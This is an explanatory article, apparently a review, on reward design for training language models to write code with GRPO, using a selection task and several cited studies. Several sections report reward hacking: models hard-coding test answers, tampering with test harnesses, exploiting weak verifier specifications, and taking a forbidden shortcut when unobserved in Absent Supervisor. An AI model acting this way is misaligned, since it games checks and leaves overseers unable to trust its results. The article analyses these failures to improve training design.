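# Penalising shortcut heuristics when training language models to write code

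## Rewarding programs by their results, and two kinds of shortcut

When a language model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, it writes programs, software runs them and scores the results, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The model can often earn much of the score with a shortcut, which is a program that avoids the work the task's designer intended. For example, a model asked to pick the best combination of items from a catalogue may write a program that ranks the items by individual value and takes the top few, ignoring how they affect one another. A model asked for a function that passes ten tests may write one that recognises the ten inputs and returns the expected answers.

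Reward designers can respond to shortcuts by improving how they score a program's results. They can also inspect how the program works and deduct reward when it looks like a shortcut. Training with this penalty may remove the shortcut, but it may only teach the model to write a version that the check doesn't detect.

### Training on verifiable results

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A reward is verifiable when a fixed procedure can decide whether an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests for code, proof checking for formal logic, and the final result for games.

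In each round of training, the language model, called the policy, receives a description of a task and writes several programs for it. The programs differ because the model chooses each token (a word or a fragment of one) partly at random. A harness, which is ordinary software with no learning in it, runs each program under a time limit and scores it, for example by the share of tests passed or the value of the solution found. A training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the high-scoring programs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so, which doesn't require showing the model a correct program.

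*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, logic and programming-contest problems, sampling 16 answers to each question. For the contest problems, a compiler ran the code against predefined test cases. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the right tags, and it did not depend on the method used to solve the problem. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models (networks that learn to grade answers) out of this training because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

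An outcome-only reward depends solely on what the program produces when it runs. A month earlier, the same company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checks of this sort as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That is fair in comparison with a learned grader, since long or flattering answers don't score higher on a test suite. But a test suite can pass a wrong program, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as the only failure mode left in RLVR. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) names two mundane causes: checkers that run only the visible tests, and checkers that accept whatever a program prints as evidence that it is correct.

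Turning scores into parameter changes needs some standard of comparison, because 0.6 is a good score on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the policy's other attempts at the same task instead. If a group of $G$ programs earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of program $i$ is

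$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four programs pass 10, 6, 6 and 2 of a task's ten tests. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.283, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every token of the best program more probable and every token of the worst one less probable, while the two average programs contribute nothing. Because all tokens in a program share one advantage, the update also reinforces any bad lines in a good program.

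*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on a convention. If the standard deviation divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the same group gives ±1.22. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all four rewards are equal. The four advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the task. Subtracting the mean also cancels any amount added to every reward in a group, so a penalty applied equally to every program in the group has no effect.

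### Synergistic Dependency Selection

Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, built a task on which simple rules look attractive but often do badly. The task, Synergistic Dependency Selection (SDS), is a variant of the quadratic knapsack problem. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) describes the ordinary version, in which each item has a weight and a profit, each pair of items has an interaction value that counts only when both are in the knapsack, and the total weight must stay within a capacity. SDS has no such capacity, and an item's "weight" in SDS is its own value, so a higher weight is better.

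Write $x_i = 1$ if the program selects item $i$ and $x_i = 0$ if it does not. The score of a selection is

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $W_{ij}$ the interaction between $i$ and $j$, positive or negative. A valid selection must also satisfy four sorts of constraint:

- The number of items lies between a lower and an upper bound.
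- An item with a prerequisite appears only if the prerequisite does.
- Two items that exclude each other never appear together.
- No group contributes more than one item.

The policy writes a program that reads an SDS instance and prints a selection, which the harness then scores. In many of the instances that Massoudi and colleagues generated, the interactions are much larger in magnitude than the weights. One family has weights between −2 and 2 and interactions between −20 and 20, so an item's weight alone is a poor predictor of whether it belongs in the selection.

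A four-item instance shows the difficulty. The program must choose exactly two of A, B, C and D, whose weights are 5, 4, 1 and 1. Choosing A and B together incurs a penalty of 10, and choosing C and D together earns a bonus of 12. There are no other pair effects or constraints.

| Selection | Sum of weights | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| A, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, D | 6 | 0 | 6 |
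| B, C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B, D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C, D | 2 | +12 | 14 |

A shortcut program sorts the items by weight and returns the top two, A and B. This scores −1, the worst available result.

A more careful greedy rule calculates, before each choice, how much every remaining item would add, counting its interactions with the items already selected. Massoudi and colleagues use a rule of this type as one of their baselines. Here it starts with A, which adds 5. B would now subtract 6, while C or D would add 1, so it takes C (the tie with D makes no difference) and finishes on 6. This avoids the clash between A and B but misses the pair C and D, because neither looks worth choosing until the other is selected. A greedy rule also never reverses a choice, so it can't swap A for D, which would raise the total from 6 to 14.

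Both rules work under some conditions. If all the interactions were zero, the lazy sort would be right. The greedy rule's 6 would be the best possible score if C and D belonged to one group, because no valid selection could then include both.

### Exploration shortcuts

If the harness uses the SDS score as the reward, the reward ranks programs correctly. A program that tries all six pairs gets 14, the greedy rule gets 6 and the lazy sort gets −1. Training can still get stuck on the greedy rule, as we can see by applying the GRPO formula to different mixtures of these programs that the policy might write.

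| Programs in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two lazy sorts, one greedy rule, one full search | −1, −1, 6, 14 | −0.89, −0.89, +0.24, +1.54 |
| Three lazy sorts, one greedy rule | −1, −1, −1, 6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Four greedy rules | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When the greedy rule is grouped with three lazy sorts, it gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the optimal program gets in the mixed group, because the advantage depends only on how a program scores relative to the others in its group. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the greedy rule. Once the policy writes nothing else, every program in a group gets the same score and the training signal disappears, although that score is eight points below the best.

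Learning can restart only if the policy happens to sample a program that does a proper search. If one program in a hundred does so, a group of four contains at least one about 4% of the time, a group of 16 about 15%, and a group of 64, the size Massoudi and colleagues used, about 47%. A larger group does not help if the policy never writes such a program. This is an exploration problem, because a good program exists and would be rewarded, but the policy does not produce it.

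Language models do get stuck in this way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles, using GRPO with groups of four. In one puzzle, Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, and the reward measures exactly that. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal and learned to walk into it. Entering the water ends the episode and every step subtracts a point, so entering it quickly scored higher than wandering for a long time without finding the goal. The 7-billion-parameter model failed in the same way, but one of three runs with the largest model found the goal.

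### Specification shortcuts

Now suppose the harness runs only the four-item instance. A one-line program that prints "C, D" without reading its input scores 14, the same as the full search. Further exploration won't find a higher-scoring program, because 14 is the maximum. The reward is at fault because it gives full marks to a program that cannot solve any other instance.

This is specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without bringing about what its author intended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. A lazy sort that scores −1 is simply doing badly, and neither definition counts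 it as gaming.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine-learning results, groups systems that game the training signal separately from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. A program can do the first by returning memorised answers to exploit a weak score, and the second by rewriting the test file.

Models can take shortcuts even when a formal proof checker determines the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training in which a verifier rewarded programs that met a mathematical specification. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the returned value not be negative, so trivial programs passed. The specification for another, Farm-area, contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's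 program exploited it. The verifier was correct to accept these programs, because they met the specifications as written.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the damage in a purpose-built setting. The model is given arithmetic puzzles and can earn reward by solving them or by tampering with the test harness, while a separate check records whether the mathematics is right. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from demonstrations, about 1.2% of which showed tampering. This was enough that, during reinforcement learning, the reward from the tests climbed while the rate of mathematically correct solutions collapsed.

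### Telling the two apart

Behaviour alone does not show which kind of shortcut an agent has taken. Jueng (2026) demonstrates this in *Q-Learning Lab* with an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 for each ordinary step, and rewards lose 5% of their value with every step of delay. Pits on the way normally carry a reward of −10. When Jueng changed this to +5, the agent learned to jump into a pit in all ten runs.

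The agent fell into pits too early and too often to learn that the goal was worth more. Jueng admits to having first read this as reward hacking, which it resembles. Under the reward as written, though, a pit four steps away is worth $0.95^3 \times 5$ less the step penalties, about 4.0, while the goal is worth 6.38. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, the agent again jumped in ten times out of ten, but the pit was now worth 16.86, so jumping in was the better choice under the reward. The behaviour fits reward hacking only when the pit's reward is above 7.774, the point at which the pit becomes worth more than the goal.

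The test is whether the shortcut is the best available behaviour under the written reward. Nobody can compute the best program in general, but if someone can produce one that does the job properly and outscores the shortcut, the policy has an exploration problem. This is the case for SDS, where Massoudi and colleagues ran CP-SAT, a standard constraint solver, on their instances and it scored well above the greedy rule. When the shortcut is a hard-coded test answer, a program that does the job properly can at most tie with it.

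Published diagnoses do not always make this distinction. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration for two further puzzles, but that explanation fits only one of them well. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but instead moves back and forth over one arrow tile, collecting about 22 points. Laps would have earned roughly 50 under the same reward, so exploration did fail. In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden short cut carries no penalty when nobody is watching. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, while its hidden safety score was about 25. More exploration could hardly have raised a reward that was already near its maximum, so the fault was in the reward itself.

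A shortcut can also change category when the test data change. If every training instance has negligible interactions, a lazy sort earns full marks and becomes a specification shortcut, caused by the choice of instances. On SDS as Massoudi and colleagues designed it, a lazy sort is usually an exploration shortcut. A hard-coded answer is nearly always a specification shortcut, but the policy must still produce one by chance before training can reinforce it, which is why a few demonstrations did so much harm in *Countdown-Code*. Wider exploration gives a policy stuck on greedy rules its best chance of finding something better, but it also gives a policy with a leaky test harness more chances to find the leak.

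### What a penalty has to justify

A structural check tests how a program works or what it uses, rather than what it outputs. A structural reward is a bonus or penalty based on such a check. For example, Massoudi and colleagues apply a small penalty when a program's text has references to sorting and weights but none to interactions. Whether such a penalty makes sense depends on the kind of shortcut it targets.

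A penalty on an exploration shortcut helps the policy search. The outcome reward already ranks the right program highest, so the penalty only needs to lower the reward for the easy program while the policy tries others, and in principle the designer can remove it later. Its success is easy to judge because the trusted outcome score should rise. If the score does not rise, the penalty has achieved nothing, even if few lazy sorts remain. The main danger is a false alarm, where the check punishes a good program that resembles a bad one.

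A penalty on a specification shortcut is harder to get right, because it has to correct the definition of success. The designer cannot remove it later, since the reward without it would favour the shortcut again. It must also catch every variant that the reward scores too highly, including variants nobody has seen yet. The training reward cannot show whether the penalty worked, because a policy that has stopped hard-coding answers and one that hard-codes them in a form the check misses may both score highly. The designer therefore needs an independent measurement and, if a good one is available, should consider putting it in the reward in place of the penalty.

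### Outcome-only rewards or structural checks

A check on method can only encode methods its designer has thought of, which is the best reason to reward outcomes alone. DeepSeek-AI left its model's reasoning process unconstrained because it hypothesised that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

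Dharna and colleagues retell the most famous example, from the game of Go. In the second game of a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo program placed a stone on the fifth line of the board at move 37. Players learn to make that type of move only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, even though a bonus for good form would have counted against it.

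Both examples had favourable conditions, however. Winning at Go and getting the right number in a mathematics competition are close to perfect specifications. DeepSeek's model also solved about one competition problem in six before the training began, so the reward had good answers to reinforce. These successes are much weaker evidence where the policy hardly ever writes a good program or the tests are leaky.

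The case for structural checks also starts from the fact that an outcome reward can rank only the programs the policy writes. Standard ways of widening the search do not always help. When Çağatan and Zhao added a bonus for randomness in the choice of tokens, a small bonus left the exploits in place and a larger one made the output incoherent. Massoudi and colleagues argue that blocking a model's easiest shortcut can matter more than giving it rich hints towards a good solution. In their experiment, the trained policy scored about 5% below the best known results with structural checks and about 35% below without them, though that comparison removed several checks at once.

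A reward computed only from a program's output can miss a specification shortcut. On the four-item instance, the program that searches all six pairs and the program that prints "C, D" produce the same output, so any such reward scores them equally. To tell them apart, someone has to read the code, or change the items' weights and run both programs again.

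## The outcome term: scores, feasibility gates and baselines

On SDS, the raw score already ranks programs correctly, but the designer still has to turn it into a reward. Massoudi and colleagues found that modest changes at this step could ruin the trained policy. They compared four versions of the outcome term, training each with three random seeds and testing every run on 1,000 held-out instances. The pass rate is the share of instances on which the policy's program printed a selection that met every constraint.

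| Outcome term | How it pays | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | Normalised score, or zero if any constraint is broken | 97.8% |
| Soft gate | Normalised score minus 0.15 per broken constraint | 57.4% |
| Greedy bonus | Hard gate, plus a bonus for beating a greedy solver | 65.3% |
| Larger estimated maximum | Hard gate, with a different normalisation | 70.4% |

Each alternative had a sensible rationale. The soft gate gives credit for near misses, the greedy bonus directly rewards avoiding the shortcut, and the larger maximum is a safer upper limit on the score.

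### From raw score to reward

The total reward gives a weight of 0.1 to format, 0.2 to an execution term (which covers whether the program runs, whether its selection is valid and how the code is built) and 0.7 to the outcome term, which Massoudi and colleagues call the nominal reward. The harness computes the nominal reward in four steps:

1. It runs the program and calculates the raw score $s$ of the selection.
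2. It divides $s$ by an estimated maximum, $B = W_{\max} + I_{\max}$.
3. It clips the result to between 0 and 1.
4. It replaces the result with zero if the selection breaks any constraint.

Using the estimate $B$ avoids having to solve every training instance exactly. If a selection may hold at most $U$ items, $W_{\max}$ is the sum of the $U$ largest positive weights. $I_{\max}$ is the average positive interaction multiplied by the smaller of two counts: the number of pairs that $U$ items can form, $U(U-1)/2$, and the number of positive interactions.

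For the four-item instance, where the full search scored 14, the greedy rule 6 and the lazy sort −1, $B$ is 9 + 12 = 21. The search therefore gets 0.67 and the greedy rule 0.29. Clipping raises the lazy sort's −0.05 to zero, the same as an invalid selection. Only the execution term separates the lazy sort from an invalid selection. It adds 0.3 for a valid selection and subtracts 0.03 per violation, up to a total of 0.2, before being multiplied by its weight of 0.2.

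Dividing scores by $B$ affects training even though every program in a GRPO group faces the same instance and so has the same $B$. GRPO's division by the group's spread does not fully cancel $B$, because the format and execution terms are not divided by it. A larger $B$ therefore gives the score less weight relative to those terms. Clipping also erases any difference between programs that score above $B$.

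In the normalisation study, Massoudi and colleagues replaced the average-based $I_{\max}$ with the sum of the largest positive interactions, as many as the selection has room for. The two formulas agree when there is room for every positive interaction, as in the four-item instance. Suppose a selection can hold three items, and so three pairs, and the positive interactions are 18, 12, 6, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 7, so the original formula gives 21, and the new one gives 18 + 12 + 6 = 36. A selection's interactions can't total more than 36, but they might total more than 21. If all the weights are zero, a selection with a value of 21 scores 1 under the original formula and 0.58 under the new one.

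The three runs with the new formula passed 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5% of instances. Of the 888 failures, 829 were broken constraints and the rest were timeouts. The mean gap rose from 4.1% to 31.1%, but an invalid selection counts as a 100% gap, and invalid selections and timeouts account for nearly 30 of the 31.1 points. Valid selections were about as good as before, though the instances the programs still solved may have been the easier ones.

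Massoudi and colleagues call the normalisation a "load-bearing design choice" but don't explain how it affects training. Perhaps a larger $B$ shrinks the reward for every valid selection and so weakens the incentive to obey the constraints. But the third run used the same formula and did slightly better on validity than the original recipe, so chance in training must also matter a lot. Three runs are too few to say how much of the drop the formula caused.

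### Hard and soft gates

The soft gate replaces the all-or-nothing rule with

$$R_{\text{soft}} = \max\bigl(0, \min(1,\; s/B - 0.15\,N_{\text{vio}})\bigr),$$

where $N_{\text{vio}}$ is the number of broken constraints. The hope was that a program one violation away from an excellent solution would earn enough to survive and improve.

Breaking a constraint can raise the score by more than the 0.15 penalty. Suppose that C and D in the four-item instance exclude each other. The best valid selection is then A and C, which scores 0.29, while the forbidden pair C and D scores 0.67 − 0.15 = 0.52. The execution term favours valid selections, which narrows the difference but doesn't close it. With all the weights applied, breaking one constraint increases the total reward whenever it raises the normalised score by more than about 0.24. Here it raises the score by 0.38, so the soft gate has created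 a specification shortcut that the reward didn't have before.

The results fit this account. The pass rate fell to 57.4%, and the most common failure was selecting an item without its prerequisite. The mean gap was 43.5%, nearly all of it from the 42.6% of instances without a valid selection. The policy had therefore begun writing programs that broke the rules, rather than going back to poor greedy programs that obeyed them.

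Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to write fast programs for competitive-programming problems. Their gated reward gave credit for speed only to correct programs, while their additive reward credited correctness and speed separately. In their comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, both rewards used a yes-or-no test of speed against human solutions.

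| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Speed gated by correctness | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Correctness and speed added | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

The additive reward gave credit to programs that were fast but wrong, so the policy wrote more wrong programs. Better tests account for part of the gated reward's advantage over the first row, since they raised correctness to 46.9% even without a reward for speed. The comparison between the gated and additive rewards is cleaner because both used the improved tests. Chambon and colleagues also found that yes-or-no credit for speed mostly worked better than finer grading, which they attribute to noise in the timings. That finding may not apply to SDS, where the harness can score a given selection exactly.

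### What the hard gate costs

A hard gate might leave training with too little information. If all 64 programs in a group break a constraint, the outcome term is zero for every one of them and provides no basis for ranking them. To measure how often this happens, Massoudi and colleagues reran the training with extra logging and reconstructed 1,284 groups. At least one program was valid in 85.8% of them. The average number of valid programs per group rose from 23 in the first third of training to 39 in the second and 51 in the last.

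The share of groups with no valid program did not shrink, however. It was 11% early on, 18% in the middle and 14% at the end. The outcome term gave no training signal for these groups, although the execution term could still favour programs with fewer violations. Overall, the gate left the policy enough signal to learn from, but the policy still produced no valid programs for some instances.

One valid program in a group is enough to teach validity, but it teaches nothing about quality. If a single program out of 64 earns anything, its advantage on the outcome term is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, whether it is an excellent search or a crude greedy rule. Quality counts only when several valid programs compete, and even then invalid programs can protect the greedy ones by holding down the average. Take a late-training group on the original four-item instance with 13 invalid programs, 50 greedy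 ones earning 0.29 and one search earning 0.67:

| Program | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | +3.41 | +3.4 |
| Greedy rule | 50 | +0.41 | +20.5 |
| Invalid | 13 | −1.84 | −23.9 |

The search program gets the most reinforcement of any single program, but the greedy programs together get six times as much. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) calls this problem "frequency dominance", where common mediocre solutions can outweigh rare better ones. Its remedy is to calibrate the rewards by ranking the solutions. A model trained this way improved by 2.4 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 3.5 on USACO, two programming benchmarks that require exact solutions, while training on raw scores produced no such gains. In the SDS example, if the 13 invalid programs became valid greedy ones, the greedy programs would score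 slightly below the group's average and lose their positive advantage.

The hard gate also makes it risky to write programs that search more widely. Massoudi and colleagues' greedy baseline found a valid selection on 98.3% of test instances and fell 22.8% short of the best known score on average, so it earned about three-quarters of the available score. Even if a wider search always made perfect selections when they were valid, it would need to be valid about three-quarters of the time to match that average. Early in training, only 36% of all the policy's programs were valid. A slow search can also exceed the five-second limit and earn nothing. Timeouts were the only remaining failures for the policy trained with the hard gate and structural checks. Those instances averaged 74 items, compared with 23 for the rest.

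The hard gate prevents the policy from gaining reward by breaking constraints, but it does little to discourage a valid greedy rule. If anything, it favours the greedy rule as the safer choice until the policy can write a reliable search.

### Paying programs to beat a greedy rule

The most direct remedy is to run a greedy solver on the same instance and pay the policy only for doing better. Massoudi and colleagues call this oracle anchoring, although the "oracle" here is a greedy baseline. They added the following bonus to the usual reward, where $\delta$ is the program's normalised score minus the greedy solver's:

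$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \begin{cases} 1 + 10\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0.001,\\ 0 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 0.001,\\ -0.5 & \text{if } \delta < -0.001.\end{cases}$$

A program that beats the solver by 0.1 gets a bonus of 2, one that ties gets nothing, and one that loses gets a penalty of 0.5 regardless of the margin. The three runs had a mean pass rate of 65.3% with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and 31.7% of outputs broke a constraint.

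The reported gap to the best known score was 40.6%, worse than the 22.8% of the greedy solver that the policy was meant to beat. This figure is hard to interpret. Massoudi and colleagues state that the gaps in their main results cover only valid selections, but they give the untrained model's gap as 28.7% both with invalid selections excluded and with them counted as 100%. The two gaps can't both be 28.7%, because 14.4% of that model's results were invalid. If the 40.6% also includes invalid selections, they account for most of it.

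GRPO partly explains the poor result. All programs in a group are compared with the same greedy score, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. A plain margin over the greedy solver would therefore give the same training signal as the raw score. Only the nonlinear parts of the formula can change that signal, and some of them are unhelpful. The flat penalty of 0.5 is the same whether a program loses to the greedy solver narrowly or badly. In a group with three losing programs and one greedy program, the bonuses are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which gives the greedy program an advantage of +1.73, the same as under the raw score. The bonus discourages greedy programs only when the policy has already written something better, and the raw score does that too.

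The formula printed by Massoudi and colleagues also doesn't require a solution to be valid. If C and D exclude each other in the four-item instance, the greedy solver's 6 is the best valid score, so no valid program can earn the bonus. The forbidden pair scores 8 points more, a normalised margin of 0.38, and would earn a bonus of 4.8. Even after multiplying by the execution term's weight of 0.2, the bonus is 0.96, while the best valid selection earns 0.20 from the outcome term. If the code follows the printed formula, the bonus rewards the policy for breaking constraints, much as the soft gate does.

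Massoudi and colleagues attribute the failure to a "signal conflict", in which the bonus varied so much that it overwhelmed the signal from the feasibility gate and taught the model to gamble on high-scoring but invalid selections. This explanation is conjecture, since they do not report measuring the variance of each term or testing a smaller bonus.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) supports this theoretically. It proves that when several rewards are added together, the GRPO advantage correlates most strongly with the one that varies most. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward supplies 91% of the total that determines GRPO's divisor. A large divisor shrinks the contribution of every reward in the group, including the difference between obeying a constraint and breaking it. The greedy bonus could plausibly dominate in this way because it has a slope of 10 and jumps at the threshold.

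But a variable bonus is harmful mainly if it rewards the wrong behaviour. If invalid selections could receive it, the incentive itself is at fault, and scaling the bonus down would reduce the problem without fixing it. Giving the bonus only to valid selections, at its original size, would separate the two explanations. Massoudi and colleagues don't report that run, so their result is stronger evidence against this particular bonus than against baselines in general.

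### Rewarding improvement in CALM

A baseline worked better for Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*. Their system keeps a pool of heuristics, which are short programs that make the key decisions inside a solver. It shows a language model one or more of them, asks for a new one and trains the model with GRPO on the result. The reward compares the new heuristic with those in the prompt:

| Result | Reward |
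|---|---|
| No usable heuristic | −1 to −0.75 |
| Same performance as a heuristic in the prompt | −0.6 |
| Worse than the best one in the prompt | −0.375 to 0 |
| Better than the best one in the prompt | 1 to 2 |

Within the last two bands, the reward depends on the relative difference in performance, capped at 100%. Programs that reproduce an existing heuristic get the lowest reward of any working program, lower even than new approaches that perform worse.

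This design avoids two weaknesses of the greedy bonus. A usable heuristic always earns more than an unusable one, so no score can make up for a failure. The maximum reward is 2, so a single lucky result can't outweigh everything else. The baseline also rises as the pool improves, whereas the greedy solver's score on an SDS instance is fixed.

Huang and colleagues tested the reward on two problems. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and the program must pack them into as few bins as possible. In the orienteering problem, the program must collect as much value as possible on a route of limited length. They averaged three runs and measured how far the results fell short of a reference value.

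| Training | Bin packing | Orienteering |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.71% | 17.41% |
| Fixed reward for improving, fixed penalty otherwise | 1.04% | 17.44% |
| Reward proportional to performance against the starting heuristic | 1.24% | 21.30% |
| No reinforcement learning | 1.78% | 19.89% |

On orienteering, rewarding performance alone did worse than not training the model at all. The fixed reward nearly matched the full one there, so the gain seems to come from rewarding heuristics that improve on their parents, and little of it from scaling the reward by the size of the improvement. Each alternative also dropped the special penalty for copying, so the experiment doesn't isolate that penalty's effect. The penalty should be easy to dodge, because it applies only when two heuristics perform identically. A small change to a constant that slightly worsens the result raises the reward from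 −0.6 to almost zero.

CALM also treats any heuristic that uses randomness as unusable and gives it a reward of −0.75. This rule would reject the simulated annealing programs that the successful SDS policy learned to write. Simulated annealing is a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. A reward that is otherwise based on outcomes can therefore exclude good programs because of the method they use.

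The choice of baseline affects how much a policy can learn from its score. If few attempts beat the baseline, most of them look equally bad. *Compiler-R1* (2025), which trains models to choose sequences of compiler optimisations, measures improvement over the original program rather than over the compiler's own optimised output, because this gives a denser and more consistent signal.

### Training instances as part of the reward

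A scoring formula can penalise a shortcut only on instances where the shortcut does badly. Massoudi and colleagues generated ten types of SDS instance, and sorting works much better on some types than on others.

Dense Deceptive instances, which have weights of up to 2 and interactions of up to 20 in either direction, make up 20% of the total. Suppose a lazy sort picks the five heaviest items. Their weights add up to 10 at most, but the five items form ten pairs. If every pair interacts and the values spread evenly over their range, the sum of the interactions has a standard deviation of about 37 points around an average of zero. The lazy sort's score then falls below zero roughly 40% of the time. Another 15% are even more extreme, with weights between −1 and 1 and interactions between −25 and 25.

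Structural Trap instances, a further 15%, contain chains of four to seven items linked by prerequisites, with a "bait" value of 100 and a "trap" value of −10. Presumably the item worth 100 requires several worth −10. A lazy sort that selects the bait without its prerequisites breaks a constraint, so it scores nothing under the hard gate. A greedy rule that respects the constraints would reject the prerequisites one at a time and never reach the bait.

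In 5% of instances, the generator ensures that the greedy rule succeeds. A full search can at best match the rule's score there, and it scores lower if it times out. These instances teach the policy that the greedy rule works, which is true for them.

Each training run used only 360 instances. On average, about 126 would have had interactions far larger than the weights, and about 18 would have favoured the greedy rule. Massoudi and colleagues did not vary this mix, so nobody knows how much of their policy's success depends on it.

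Chambon and colleagues measured how the training data affected the speed of the programs a model wrote. The original tests in their collection took 0.088 seconds on average, too little time to tell a good algorithm from a slow one. By their criterion, at most 3.8% of problems had tests that separated correct human solutions by speed. New tests with larger inputs raised this to 48.2%. When they trained on problems without enough separation, using an otherwise strong reward, the share of programs that were correct and among the fastest 30% fell by a relative 43.5%. Adding a simple speed reward to the original tests had barely helped.

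The easiest fix for an exploration shortcut may be to choose instances that widen the difference in score between the shortcut and a proper solution. This doesn't require anyone to define what a shortcut looks like in code.

### Right answers and the intended procedure

Even a reward that favours good results may not teach the procedure the designer intended. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested this on two problems with known solution methods. Their models wrote answers in text rather than programs, so the method a model stated did not have to be the one that produced its answer.

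In activity scheduling, the model receives a list of activities with start and finish times and must choose as many as possible without overlaps. A greedy rule that sorts activities by finish time and takes each one that fits is optimal. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the model must find the longest sequence of rising values in a list, skipping entries where necessary. The standard method is dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions to smaller parts of the list. Every instance had only one optimal selection, so Alam and Rastogi could check both the size of the answer and the items chosen.

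They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under several rewards. One gave credit only for the right number, such as "3 activities", and another only for the exact list of items. At test time they took 256 samples per problem and scored the most common answer.

| Task and reward | Right number | Right items |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, before training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling, reward for the number | 68% | 34% |
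| Scheduling, reward for the exact items | 74% | 72% |
| Subsequence, reward for the number | 58% | 8% |
| Subsequence, reward for the exact items | 63% | 42% |

On the subsequence problem, the model rewarded for the number often got it right but couldn't identify the items in the sequence. It also stopped showing its reasoning after a few updates. Rewarding the exact items considerably narrowed the gap between accuracy on the number and accuracy on the items. A third reward, which gave partial credit for a correct start to the list, led to about the same accuracy on the items and higher accuracy on the number, at 70%.

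Requiring a more demanding result left much less room for guessing, but it didn't show that the model had learned the method. On scheduling, the models often began with a list of activities that they presented as sorted. After training on the exact items, that list was fully correct in only 2% of cases, although the final selection was usually right. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the answer did not reliably depend on the sorting step. The model may have compared finish times without showing it in its text, so the evidence is more informative about the written explanation than about the computation behind it.

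For the subsequence problem, Alam and Rastogi trained a separate statistical model to predict the language model's answers from simple features of the list, such as how often neighbouring values rise. The features explained none of the variation in the answers before training and 74% to 87% afterwards, which they took as a sign that the language model had learned heuristics. However, the features included the results of several approximate solution methods, which often give the correct length, so a model that had learned to solve the problem properly would also have been fairly predictable.

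Code reduces this uncertainty, because a program's output comes from the instructions that ran. For example, a sort that the program never uses can't improve its score. But a program can still produce the correct output with a method that fails on other inputs, so designers also use hidden and altered tests.

When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the sorting step alone, giving credit only for a correctly sorted list, accuracy on the scheduling task fell to nearly zero, because the model printed the sorted list and ignored the overlaps. Combining the sorting reward with the rewards for the number and the items raised accuracy only to the level of the item reward alone. The model could still recover if they switched to rewarding the right number after 10 updates on sorting alone, but after 30 it made no progress even on the problems it was training on.

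## The structural term: detecting a lazy sort in the program text

A valid greedy program still earns reward under the hard gate, so Massoudi and colleagues also adjust the reward based on the program's text. They penalise lazy sorts and give a bonus for words that suggest the program treats the items as connected. This adjustment is part of the execution term, which has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward.

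The penalty appears to be the only published one aimed at lazy sorts. It most resembles Huang and colleagues' rule against heuristics that use randomness, which also rejects a method regardless of its results.

### The rule and the keyword bonus

The harness extracts the program from the model's answer, runs it and converts its text to lower case. It then subtracts 0.2 from the execution reward if three conditions all hold:

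- The text contains "sorted".
- The text contains "weight".
- The text does not contain "interactions".

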